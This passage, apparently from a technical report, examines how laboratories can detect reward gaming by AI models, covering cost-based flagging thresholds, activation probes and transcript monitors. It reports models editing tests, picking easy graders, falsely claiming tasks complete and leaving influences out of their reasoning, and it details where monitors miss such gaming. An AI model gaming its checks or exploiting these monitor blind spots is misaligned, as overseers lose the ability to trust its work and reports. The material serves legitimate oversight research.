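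A fixed FPR is still easier to set, because it requires only labelled honest episodes and no estimate of the base rate or of $B$. It also makes sense when false positives are directly harmful, such as when a flag blocks an action or lowers the reward for honest work.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes both approaches for probes that monitor AI agents. The first maximises detection within a false-alarm budget. The second sets a benefit per detection and a cost per false alarm, and maximises the difference. Gao's experiments use a false-alarm budget because the costs of false reviews and blocks had not been measured. They cover high-stakes requests, refusals and attacks on agents, not reward gaming. Gao's formula for the second approach multiplies the benefit by recall and the cost by the FPR, so both figures have to include the base rate. For the laboratory, the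 benefit would be $\pi(B-c)$ and the cost $(1-\pi)c$.

Intrusion detection provides a worked case with measured detectors. Gaffney and Ulvila derived an expected-cost formula for intrusion detectors in 2001, and Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate and extend it. They assume that a missed intrusion costs $C$ times as much as a false alarm and that correct responses cost nothing. In units of one false alarm, and provided that someone responds to every alarm, the expected cost per network session is then

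$$(1-\pi) f + C \pi (1-r)$$

They applied this to a detector similar to one from a 1998 evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 43 of 660,000 sessions a day were intrusion attempts. With $C = 500$, which they chose for illustration, the most lenient of the detector's five settings had the lowest cost. Its FPR was 0.015% and its recall was 72%.

At that setting, only about 24% of alarms are correct, while Axelsson's target is at least 50%. Only the strictest setting, with an FPR of 0.002% and a recall of 60%, meets his target, but its expected cost is about 40% higher. Ulvila and Gaffney conclude that people should not judge detectors by the area under the ROC curve, by their distance from a goal or by their false-alarm rate alone.

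However, their calculation assumes that the security officer responds equally well to every alarm, and Axelsson worried that officers stop doing so when most alarms are false. If the lower precision led the officer to dismiss more than about 16% of the real alarms, the strict setting would be cheaper after all. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also note that investigators might ignore further alerts after too many false ones. A laboratory could test for this by slipping known cases of gaming into the review queue and counting how many its reviewers miss.

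### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

In card fraud, the bank knows the possible loss before it investigates. The cost model that Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (2000) built with a bank's help, in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, uses this. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and an investigation costs a fixed overhead. A payment smaller than the overhead isn't worth investigating, so it goes through. A detector decides which of the larger payments to investigate.

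This cut-off is simpler than comparing the overhead with the probability of fraud times the amount, but it removes only payments that wouldn't be worth investigating even if they were certainly fraudulent. With an overhead of \$80, a \$500 payment with a 10% chance of fraud is far above the cut-off, but its expected loss is \$50, so it isn't worth investigating.

The study also shows that a more accurate detector can save less money. On half a million card records from Chase, about a fifth of them fraudulent, the best single classifier was right 88.8% of the time and saved \$840,000 of a possible \$1.47 million. A combination of 50 classifiers was right 89.6% of the time and had a larger gap between recall and FPR, but it saved only \$818,000. The learning methods had minimised the number of errors without accounting for how much money each one cost.

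For network intrusions, Stolfo and colleagues could no longer read the damage from a record. They called it very difficult to define because it depends on the kind of attack and the site under attack, and they left open how an organisation should set such costs rationally. The damage from reward gaming is even harder to estimate. A gamed episode in an evaluation might change nothing, or it might distort a measurement that a release decision depends on, as the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. In training, the damage depends on what the model goes on to learn.

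The next table shows how the threshold changes if the \$2,000 is ten times too high or too low. The base rate is 1%, a review still costs \$50, and the bell curves are the same.

| Saving per catch | Break-even probability | FPR | Recall | Flags a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$200 | 25% | 0.4% | 61% | 995 |
| \$2,000 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 87% | 4,580 |
| \$20,000 | 0.25% | 16% | 97% | 17,000 |

The ideal number of reviews varies by a factor of 17, which makes it hard to decide how many reviewers to hire. But all three figures are above 500. If the stakes are similar across episodes, a laboratory that can read only 500 episodes should read the same 500 in every case, so it doesn't need to know $B$ to use its existing reviewers well.

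A laboratory with more reviewers does have to choose a value for $B$. If it uses the threshold for \$2,000 and the true value is \$20,000, it gives up about \$1.4 million a week out of a possible \$18.6 million. If the true value is \$200, it loses \$54,000 a week instead of gaining \$71,000. Because the net saving is proportional to $B$ apart from the review costs, the right figure to use when $B$ is uncertain is the average of the plausible values, which depends mostly on the largest ones. If \$200, \$2,000 and \$20,000 are equally likely, the average is \$7,400 and the break-even probability is about 0.7%, well below the 2.5% for the middle value.

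Training could make $B$ much larger than the direct harm of one episode. A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that each rewarded case of gaming leads to $m$ further cases on average, and that each of those leads to $m$ more. The total, counting the original, is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{for } m < 1$$

With $m = 0.5$ the harm doubles, and with $m = 0.9$ it is ten times as large. If $m$ is 1 or more, gaming grows until it dominates the run, and assigning a fixed harm to each episode is no longer meaningful. Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs look more like this last case, since they ended in gaming every time on the standard problems. Bank fraud can also spread, as thieves copy a method that works, but training automatically reinforces the gaming that a detector misses.

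According to Stolfo and colleagues, some industries tolerate minor fraud as a cost of doing business, and car insurers approve claims for broken windscreens without checking them because an investigation would cost too much. This practice may not suit training, because a laboratory that never reviewed minor gaming would keep rewarding it.

The tenth catch of the same exploit is usually worth much less than the first. After the first, developers can repair the flaw and then search for similar episodes automatically. In card fraud, by contrast, each stolen card causes a separate loss. Reviewers of gaming should therefore spread their effort over different tasks and kinds of suspicious behaviour, even if the 500 highest scores all come from one broken test.

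Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the response to a detected intrusion comes in time to prevent all damage. In training, a review prevents the harm only if it finishes before the episode's reward affects the model. A later review can still lead to a repaired task or a restart from an earlier version of the model, but either one saves less than the full $B$. Training also has no equivalent of the cardholders whose complaints reveal many of the frauds that banks miss.

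### What a review costs in practice

The \$50 is uncertain too. Stolfo and colleagues say banks closely guard their real overhead, because thieves who knew it could keep their thefts below it. Their experiments used several assumed values, including \$80 and \$90, which they thought were probably reasonable. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies rarely share such costs. They advise organisations to estimate their own by going through the steps of a response, counting both the responder's time and the disruption to users during an investigation. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes comparing defences by the total dollar cost of labour, computing resources and damage from attacks.

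Review time probably varies more than pay. Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts an hour for a network analyst means five minutes each. At an assumed \$100 an hour, a five-minute review costs about \$8, and with $B$ at \$2,000 it breaks even at a probability of 0.4%. If a reviewer needs two hours to understand a long coding episode, the review costs \$200 and breaks even at 10%. METR found that some cases required familiarity with the task and careful reading, which suggests that network alerts are a poor guide to review time for the harder episodes. A laboratory can measure this by timing its own reviewers on only a few dozen episodes of each kind. The machine cost of scoring every episode doesn't affect the break-even probability, since the laboratory pays it wherever it puts the threshold.

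Reviewers also make mistakes, which raises the threshold. Suppose that they recognise a share $s$ of the gamed episodes they read and wrongly condemn a share $e$ of the honest ones, and that each wrong verdict does harm $H$. A review is then worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{c + eH}{sB + eH}$$

If reviewers recognise 80% of gamed episodes and never condemn an honest one, the break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. If they also condemn 2% of honest episodes, at a cost of \$1,000 each, it rises to 4.3%. These error rates are invented. Thaman disagreed with his own fixed rules in a few cases, which shows that verdicts on gaming can differ, but these disagreements measure errors in the rules, not in the reviewer. Having two people judge the same episodes independently would show how often they disagree, though not how often both miss the same exploit.

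## Detecting gaming from internal activations

The calculations so far took a detector's recall and FPR as given. For a probe, both depend on how its developers build it, especially on what their training labels mean and how they combine thousands of token scores into one score for the episode.

### Building a probe

A developer first runs the model on many episodes and saves its activations. Probes usually read the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to and passes on. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and its list has 4,096 numbers. Developers can't easily tell in advance which layer will be most informative. Wong and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of five layers of Qwen3-4B and kept the one with the highest AUROC, which was layer 22 for the programming problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used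 a layer from the middle of the model.

Each episode then needs a label, and the choice of what to label can determine whether the probe works. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns. In one version of the task, it could edit the tests. They labelled each episode for whether the model attempted a shortcut and, separately, for whether the shortcut worked, meaning that the solution passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. They then trained three probes on each kind of label and checked how often each probe scored an attempted shortcut above honest work on the same problem. Where the model could edit the tests, the probes trained on attempts did so 96% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 13% to 65% for the probes trained on successes, two of which were worse than guessing.

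The likely reason is that only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training data had worked. Nearly all test edits therefore counted as honest under the success labels, and the probes learned to classify them as honest. Gomez's counts of gaming changed depending on whether gaming was defined by act or by outcome, and here the same choice changes what the detector learns to detect.

The last ingredient is the classifier. The simplest is logistic regression, which gives each number in the activation $x$ a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

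$$P(\text{gamed}) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Some probes first pass the activation through a small neural network, which can detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. Wong and colleagues' probe used a network with 100 hidden units, which is tiny compared with the model it monitors.

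### From token scores to an episode score

An episode has one activation per token, and its labels usually don't mark which tokens contain the exploit. The probe therefore needs a *pooling* rule that combines the token scores into one score for the episode. Kramár and colleagues compare several pooling rules in probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same formulas apply to any target, including reward gaming.

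Mean pooling averages the scores of all $n$ tokens, where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens, and the episode's score is the highest value that the average reaches:

$$m_j = \alpha\, w^\top x_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}, \quad m_0 = 0, \qquad f_{\text{moving}} = \max_j m_j$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, each token counts half as much as the next one, so a short burst of suspicious tokens is enough to raise the score.

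Attention pooling learns which tokens deserve weight. It first passes each activation through a small network to get $y_j$. Each of $H$ *heads* then has one learned vector $q_h$ that sets the weights and another, $v_h$, that sets the scores:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^\top y_j)\, v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^\top y_j)}$$

MultiMax drops the weights and takes the single highest-scoring token for each head:

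$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\, v_h^\top y_j$$

Jiang and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different rule, the average of the eight highest token scores.

### Why long episodes change the false positive rate

Suppose an exploit takes up 50 tokens, each scoring 10, and every other token scores 0. The mean score is 1 in a 500-token episode but 0.01 in a 50,000-token episode, so a threshold on the mean that catches the exploit in the short episode could miss it in the long one.

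Taking the maximum of the probe's token scores solves this problem but makes false positives more likely in longer episodes. If an honest token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, an honest episode of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false positive. At 100,000 tokens the chance is 63%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the chance should rise more slowly with length in practice.

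Both effects appear in the results of Kramár and colleagues. They used short inputs to train most of their probes and to choose thresholds, then tested on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of ordinary code.

| Pooling rule | Honest short inputs flagged | Honest long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
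| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Attention within short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The attention and MultiMax probes had the same FPR on short inputs. On long inputs, the attention probe's problem was missed attacks, while a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of honest inputs. According to the paper, attention pooling flags too much on long inputs, but its results show the opposite. The rule in the last row computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. This gives a single odd token less influence and keeps the rest of the input from diluting a brief attack.

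An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked. It flagged 1.2% of honest long inputs and missed 1.3% of long attacks, but using long inputs made training 22 times as expensive.

Reward gaming has the same problem, since one agent may finish a task in a few hundred tokens and another may take a hundred thousand. If a laboratory uses each episode's maximum score and sets one threshold for all episodes, its reviewers will mostly receive long ones, whether or not long episodes are gamed more often. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths would help, but it requires enough labelled episodes in each range. Wong and colleagues' early probes for gaming, which used the mean or only the last token, were highly sensitive to response length, and responses grew longer during training. They settled on a probe that combines attention with a maximum.

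### What a probe costs

A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations while writing its answer. The probe adds only a small calculation per token, whereas a text monitor has to process the whole transcript with a language model. Jiang and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds for their MultiMax probe and 36 milliseconds for asking Qwen3-8B to judge the same episode. They timed one episode at a time, so the figures leave out the work of fitting a probe into a system that serves many requests at once. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model, which makes a probe an obvious first stage before a text monitor.

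Training the detector takes more resources than running it. The developer needs access to the model's weights and a lot of storage for the activations used in training. At two bytes per number, one layer of Qwen3-8B produces about 8 kilobytes per token, or 0.8 gigabytes for an episode of 100,000 tokens.

Labels also cost money. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a much larger language model, judge 136,900 episodes individually. Most laboratories would need fewer for a single probe, but they would have to repeat at least part of the work for each new model, because a probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's activations and the same positions in another model mean something else. Developers can sometimes reuse old labels by running the new model on the old transcripts and recording its activations, but the new model may game in ways that those transcripts don't show.

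### A probe for gaming taught by fine-tuning

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested probes on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B). They fine-tuned each model on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit a scoring rule on otherwise harmless tasks. Each fine-tuning run produced an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. They trained the control adapter only on ordinary instructions and answers, the hack adapter only on gaming data, and four more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% gaming data.

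The detector has more steps than a plain linear probe. At each of the last four layers, a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activation as 8,000 numbers, most of them zero. The hope is that each of these numbers corresponds to one recognisable feature, which the raw activation mixes with many others. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, then keeps the directions along which these numbers vary most, and logistic regression produces a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ for each token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The final score is an average over the tokens $T$ and the layers $L$:

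$$P(\text{gamed}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

$T$ covers only the reasoning when the model writes it out, and the answer otherwise. The detector flags a response that scores 0.5 or above.

Wilhelm and colleagues trained the whole pipeline on the control and hack adapters alone, so the mixtures were new to it. The average score rose with the share of gaming data in all three families, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama, while Qwen's levelled off at the higher shares. The probe therefore works well for identifying a model that has learned to game. To test separately whether it identifies individual gamed responses, they had GPT-4o read each prompt and answer and decide whether the answer exploited the scoring rule. The next table gives the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) against those verdicts when the models answered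 directly.

| Gaming data in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores are hard to interpret without the base rate, because a detector that flags everything can also score high. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. If 80% of an adapter's answers were gamed, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89. A laboratory therefore can't get the FPR it would need from the table. The perfect scores in the first row probably mean only that the detector and GPT-4o both called every control answer honest.

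The paper also argues that activations can reveal gaming when the text still looks harmless. The comparison with GPT-4o can't support this, because it treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. When the probe flagged an answer that GPT-4o judged harmless, the flag counted as a mistake even if the probe was right.

The timing of the signal differed by model. Wilhelm and colleagues asked for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens of reasoning and tracked the score in blocks of 64 tokens. In Llama the score started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's score also rose late when the gaming share was 5% or 10%, but was more even at higher shares. These patterns held at every reasoning length. A detector that stopped suspicious responses partway through would probably work better on Llama than on Qwen, and averaging the score over all of Qwen's reasoning dilutes the stronger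 signal near the end.

Reasoning also changed the scores. For adapters with 5% or 10% gaming data, Llama and Falcon scored higher when they reasoned than when they answered directly, while Qwen's scores changed little or fell. A fixed threshold of 0.5 could therefore flag a different share of responses when only the prompt changes.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers trained the models to game. The classifier's labels recorded which adapter produced a text, not whether the text was gamed. The adapters' training datasets also differ in other ways, such as subject and style, and the classifier could use any of those differences. A model that discovers an exploit on its own during reinforcement learning might not show the same pattern.

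### The same scores inside an agent

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, an ICML workshop paper, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) put the adapters and detector from the earlier study into agents built on ReAct, a common design in which the model writes some reasoning before each action. The agents worked in two simulated environments, a text-based household called ALFWorld and an online shop called WebShop. The researchers added actions to ALFWorld for gaming the score, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. In WebShop, the failures were bad purchases.

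The probe score turned out to be a poor guide to which agents would cheat. In ALFWorld, the Qwen adapter trained only on gaming had the highest average score, 0.97, and chose the easy grader in 1.0% of its steps. The adapter trained on half gaming data scored 0.89 and chose it in 22.5%. With 10% gaming data, the average score was 0.28, below the control adapter's 0.50, yet the agent chose the easy grader in 2.5% of steps and the control in only 0.1%. (The paper also gives total exploit rates about twice as high, but these seem to count each choice of the easy grader twice, since they don't fit the 184 exploits in its prediction data.)

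Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict the agent's next action from what a monitor could know one step earlier: the probe scores, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and the context of the decision, such as the step number, the previous action and the reasoning budget. Of 7,322 steps by the Qwen agents, 53% led to a bad action, a broad class that included invalid moves and moves that undid progress. Probe scores alone predicted bad actions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Combining all three kinds of information raised the AUROC to 0.67.

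They conclude from this that a probe score needs context to be useful. The conclusion holds for bad actions in general, but most of those were not gaming. For the 184 steps that led to an explicit exploit, probe scores alone had an AUROC of 0.77, and adding everything else lowered it slightly to 0.76. The researchers preferred to measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing equals the base rate. Probe scores alone exceeded the base rate by 0.109, uncertainty and probe scores together by 0.131, and the full set by 0.111. Uncertainty may help a little, but the evidence that context improves the prediction of gaming is weak.

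A detector with an AUROC of 0.77 would also be hard to use. If reviewers read the 20% of steps with the highest risk predicted from the probe scores, they would catch about 125 of the 184 exploits, but they would read about 1,460 steps, and only 9% of those would lead to an exploit. The exploits were also concentrated in a single adapter, so some of the detector's success may have come from recognising that adapter.

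The WebShop results can't show whether context helps, because the researchers tested only one combination there, probe scores with uncertainty. For Qwen, the AUROC for a bad purchase was 0.60, based on 30 bad purchases.

Context is still likely to matter, because an agent can't choose an easy grader where none exists. A high score may indicate that a model is inclined to game, but the environment determines whether it has the chance. A laboratory that knows which of its tasks have weak graders could therefore apply a lower threshold to those tasks.

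### Gaming that nobody taught

Wong and colleagues trained probes to detect gaming that had arisen during reinforcement learning. They took responses from the original Qwen3-4B and from three training runs that had ended in gaming, and labelled each response with a program that checked for the exploit. On held-out programming responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.983. They also built an environment where the model answered medical questions and could score well by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and another where it wrote biographies and could score well by adding false details. The probes reached 0.911 on the medical questions and 0.918 on the biographies, though the biography test set had only 93 responses.

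At its best threshold, the programming probe had 92% recall and 92% precision. Together with its accuracy of 93.5%, these figures imply that about 40% of the test responses were gamed and that the FPR was about 5.6%. In the invented laboratory, where 1% of episodes are gamed, precision would be about 14%. These results may be slightly too good, because the researchers chose the layer and the threshold on the test data. The probe may also be partly detecting differences between the original model and the trained ones.

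Training on gamed responses requires that somebody has already found the exploit. The alternative is to train on related behaviour and hope that it transfers. For the programming problems, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on public datasets of deception and sycophancy, chose thresholds on that data, and then applied it to the real responses:

| Intended FPR | Actual FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
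| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

The AUROC was a respectable 0.84, but the threshold meant to flag 10% of honest responses flagged four times as many. At that rate, the invented laboratory would get 39,000 false positives a week. Transfer was worse in the other two environments, with AUROCs of 0.65 for medical answers and 0.68 for biographies.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a model that had not been fine-tuned on gaming, Qwen3-8B. Their main prompt told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so they also tried more neutral prompts. When the model could not edit the tests and the prompt no longer permitted shortcuts, it gamed 37 of 4,000 episodes, or 0.9%. They kept the same MultiMax probe and the threshold that had given an FPR of 1% on the original test data. The probe caught 73% of the gamed episodes and flagged 0.1% of the honest ones, or about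 27 correct flags and 4 false ones. This is the most encouraging result so far at a realistic base rate, although the 37 gamed episodes came from only ten problems.

When the model could edit the tests, removing the phrase made no real difference, and the model took a shortcut in 19.5% of episodes. The same threshold flagged 3.0% of honest episodes and caught 82% of gamed ones. Most false positives were honest failures, which is consistent with Kezendirane's argument. The neutral prompt still told the model that it could rewrite both files and that its only goal was to make the tests pass, so people might disagree about whether every edit was gaming.

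The same probe works before an episode ends. On the original test data, it had an AUROC of 0.987 for complete episodes and 0.949 when given three-quarters of the final turn. But a simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished code and tests, such as whether the model removed test cases, reached 0.985 without any activations. Adding those features to three activation detectors raised the AUROC to 0.997. For exploits that are visible in the final files, a probe's advantage is mainly that it works earlier.

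Activations might also give a warning before gaming becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an exploitable test program, and the rate of gaming eventually approached 65%. At intervals during training, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the tests could be exploited. Two other language models scored the answers. For each of the three questions, the researchers subtracted the average activations behind low-scoring answers from the average behind high-scoring ones, which gave a direction they could follow through training.

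All three abilities appeared in the model's answers before gaming became frequent, and removing the corresponding directions from its activations reduced gaming. Beigi and colleagues say they did not design these directions to classify gamed responses. The directions describe a whole model at one stage of training, so reviewers can't use them to choose which episodes to read, but a laboratory could review more episodes when the score rises. However, the study's forecasts of later gaming came from the model's written answers rather than its activations.

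## Detecting gaming from written reasoning and transcripts

A text monitor needs no activations or training examples, so the same monitor can check episodes from any model, including one the developer can access only over the internet. It can also give reviewers an explanation of its verdict. But it takes far more compute to run than a probe, and its accuracy depends on what it reads and how its instructions define gaming.

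### From a transcript to a score

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it reads, how often it gives a score, and how it turns the text into a number. The benchmark covers misuse of AI agents, not reward gaming, but the same choices apply.

A final answer can show a hardcoded result or a test function that does nothing, but only the commands and their outputs would show that the agent copied the result from a file of expected answers. The chain of thought may also show the plan behind an action that could be innocent, such as deleting a slow test.

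The wording of a monitor's instructions can matter as much as the text it reads. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and on attacks in which an instruction hidden in a tool's output hijacks the agent. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged whether the requests added up to something harmful had an AUROC of 0.96 on the split tasks but 0.52, about chance, on the hijacked agents. When the same model was given the same text but asked to rate the agent's latest action, the AUROC was 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the hijacked agents. This suggests asking a reward-gaming monitor about specific actions, because an honest coding episode can also be full of talk about tests and scores.

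Most text monitors write a short explanation and then a score. The scores tend to cluster on a few values, which limits the available thresholds. If 20% of honest episodes receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least 20%. The monitor that judged whole conversations had a lowest possible FPR of 63% on the hijacking data. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers for most of their monitors, which gives finer scores but requires more output.

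Another method asks for a one-word verdict and uses the probabilities that the monitor assigns to the two possible words:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This gives a continuous score, but the developer needs access to the probabilities, and the monitor writes no explanation. Quan and colleagues used this method after fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect gaming. On datasets left out of its training, the average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, although the AUROC on one dataset fell by 0.14. The probabilities became less trustworthy, because the fine-tuned model assigned much higher probabilities to some of its wrong verdicts.

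### What a text monitor costs to run

A text monitor's cost depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. Suppose that it gives a score at each point $t$ in a set $C$, reading $v_t$ tokens and writing $o_t$ tokens each time. With $n$ sampled answers per score and prices of $k_{\text{in}}$ and $k_{\text{out}}$ per token, the formula in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark gives the cost per episode as

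$$\text{cost} = k_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C} v_t \; + \; k_{\text{out}}\, n \sum_{t \in C} o_t$$

The first sum can become very large. If an episode has $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything so far after every message, it reads $\ell$ tokens the first time, $2\ell$ the second time and $N\ell$ the last time. The total is

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \ell\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

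This grows with the square of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor. The next table applies the formula to the invented laboratory's 100,000 episodes a week, assuming each episode has 200 messages of 500 tokens and reading costs \$1 per million tokens.

| When the monitor reads the episode so far | Tokens read per episode | Reading cost per week |
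|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 100,000 | \$10,000 |
| After every tenth message | 1.05 million | \$105,000 |
| After every message | 10.05 million | \$1,005,000 |

The laboratory's 500 human reviews cost \$25,000 a week. Having a monitor reread the whole transcript after every message would cost about 40 times as much. Scoring less often reduces this cost in proportion, but the cost still grows with the square of the transcript's length. A monitor that reads only the newest message avoids this growth, but it can miss an exploit spread over several steps.

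If the monitor writes 100 tokens per score at \$5 per million tokens, 200 scores add 10 cents to the cost of each episode. According to Pramod and colleagues, asking the monitor to reason step by step makes its output 10 to 100 times longer, which would raise this to between \$1 and \$10. They also note that the gap between reading patterns is usually smaller in practice than in the worst case, and many providers charge less for text the model has just processed.

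Repeated scoring is worthwhile if the monitor has to stop an episode in progress. One reading at the end is enough to choose finished episodes for review, provided the episode fits in the monitor's context window.

### How much the written reasoning helps

The best-known evidence for reading a model's reasoning comes from a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which included the agent that planned to skip every test. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during training on coding tasks. On two exploits that made the tests pass without a real solution, the monitor's recall was 95% when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. At those rates, with 1,000 gamed episodes a week, the monitor would miss 50 if it read the reasoning and 400 if it didn't.

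Those figures apply to two known exploits in one model, before any training against the monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI said that reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, so recall on newer systems may be lower than the 2025 figure.

Reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. One explanation is that the model could answer without reasoning and wrote the reasoning as a justification. If so, a monitor should be able to trust the reasoning whenever the model needed it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult classification tasks such as medical diagnosis, not reward gaming.

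They compared how often a model gives a particular answer when a fact is in the prompt, $p_1$, with how often it gives that answer when the fact is absent, $p_0$. The smallest share of those answers that the fact must have influenced is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, then the patient's sex influenced at least 20% of the right diagnoses. Another language model checks how often the written reasoning mentions this influence. To rule out justifications written after the fact, Bürger and colleagues looked separately at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning.

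On one hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either. A model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer without any written step. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that written reasoning becomes reliable when the thing a monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive steps to work out.

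If the hypothesis is right, written reasoning should reveal some kinds of gaming better than others. An agent that has to work out how a grader finds its test files will probably write some of that down. Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion takes no working out, so it may not show up in the transcript's reasoning.

Experiments by Quan and colleagues also suggest that the value of reasoning varies. Removing it from the transcripts lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 and left that of GPT-5 Nano at 0.816. On a larger set of responses, the same change raised the AUROC of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Extra text may distract a small monitor, although the study didn't test the cause. Given only the reasoning, all three models did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.655.

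These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to. For agents, Quan and colleagues usually counted any text before the first tool call in a message as reasoning, which may be only a brief remark about the next step. Many of the other responses came from GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought, so removing the reasoning probably changed them little, and the reasoning-only versions contained little to judge. OpenAI's monitor read a reasoning model's private plans, which sometimes described the exploit outright.

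### Gaming missed in long episodes

The best monitor in the tests by Quan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.962 across all 5,021 responses combined, but its performance varied widely between datasets. Two of the six datasets, METR's MALT and TRACE from the company Patronus, contain agents that use tools over many steps. TRACE has 517 human-checked coding episodes. The next table compares these two datasets with the other four for the five monitors that completed all the tests.

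| Monitor | Accuracy, other datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | AUROC, other datasets | AUROC, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The four stronger monitors lost between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points of accuracy on the tool-use episodes. Their recall fell by 25 to 28 points, so most of the extra errors were missed gaming. GPT-5 Nano also missed more gaming on these episodes, but it flagged fewer honest ones, which offset the added misses.

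Length may not be the only cause. People checked the labels in MALT and TRACE, while the labels in some of the other datasets came from a language model or were not checked at all. The datasets also contain different kinds of gaming. The four stronger monitors were at least 98% accurate on responses that altered the grading code, but only 54% to 72% accurate on the 43 responses that interfered with the wider test environment. These figures may also overstate performance on long episodes, because the study excluded episodes over 32,000 tokens, including 153 of MALT's 572.

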